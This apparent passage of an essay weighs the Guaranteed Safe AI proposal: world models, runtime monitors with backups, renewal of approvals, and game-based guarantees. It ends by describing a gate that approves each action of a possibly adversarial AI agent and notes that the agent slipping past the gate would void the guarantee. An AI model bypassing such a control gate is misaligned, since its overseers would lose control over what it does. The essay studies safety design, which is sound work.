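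Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Both replies are sound, but neither shows that the remaining guarantee will be strong enough to be useful.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every course of events that might occur, while a plan needs only one that the AI can bring about.

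A commenter on Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers can design systems to be verifiable and that the laws of everyday physics are known. Knowing the physics is of limited help because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, even perfect knowledge of physics can't settle whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

People are hard to model. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a set of behaviours certain to include the real ones. An engineer can always do this by letting the person in the game do anything. But the person could then do harm after any reply, so every chatbot would have value 0, even one that refuses every request. Narrowing the set makes the guarantee useful again, but the engineer then has to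 know what real people won't do.

The objection is therefore strong for open-ended systems and much weaker where the design limits what can happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with the limited cases, including DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in permitted places. In these cases the two sides are closer than they seem, because engineers also use the threat modelling Hatfield-Dodds prefers to find the opponent's moves.

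### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and disabling the AI if they appear. A moving car can't just switch off its controller, so it needs a trustworthy backup to bring it to a safe state. The backup should rely on weaker assumptions than the main controller, or the same violated assumption could make both fail.

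If the model has no trolleys, a single trolley in the corridor shows that it is wrong, but wrong probabilities take longer to detect. If the model assumes that a detour succeeds 90% of the time and the true rate is 85%, detecting the difference takes about 470 deliveries when both kinds of error are kept near 5%. By then the robot has failed about 70 times, compared with the 47 failures that the model predicts. A game requires monitoring fewer frequencies than an MDP, because its guarantee holds however often people block the way.

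Suppose a controller has a risk of at most 0.001 per run while its assumptions hold, and they fail in one run in 100. Without a monitor, the total risk could be as high as 0.011. If a monitor catches 95% of the violations in time and the backup then succeeds with probability 0.99, the total is at most

0.001 + 0.01 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99), or about 0.0016

This is a large improvement, but the rate of violations and the 95% have to be estimated from experience outside the model, which is hardest for the rare events that matter most.

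Dalrymple and colleagues also propose approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. With an ε of 0.001, the possible error is 0.095 over 100 steps and 0.632 over 1,000. But ten consecutive approvals of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one of 1,000, unless the checks between them improve the model or stop a system that has gone wrong.

### Where games fit best

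Suppose a door lock has a six-digit code that the manufacturer chose at random, and it shuts down after three wrong attempts. The keypad only lets an attacker enter codes, so any strategy succeeds with probability at most three in a million. The guarantee fails if the owner changes the code to a birthday, or if the attacker can reset the counter or force the door. An engineer can list and check most such exceptions. Network protocols and access control are similar, because the attacker acts through a defined interface and the loss is a definite event.

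Aircraft power systems also fit well, because engineers can test how often switches and generators fail, and the controller can measure which power lines are live. Traffic fits over short periods. A pedestrian can move only so far in two seconds, so a game about emergency braking can include everything the person might do. A game about a whole journey either allows implausible behaviour throughout or depends on guesses about what people want.

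For AI systems, a promising arrangement is to make the AI agent the environment player and the controller a gate that approves or refuses each file access, program or message the agent requests. If every action passes through the gate, the guarantee holds whatever the agent is trying to do, even if nobody understands how the agent works. A bug that lets the agent bypass the gate would void the guarantee, so the gate's own code needs a proof as well. The game can bound the probability that a protected file leaves the system, but it can't easily express whether an approved message will mislead its reader.
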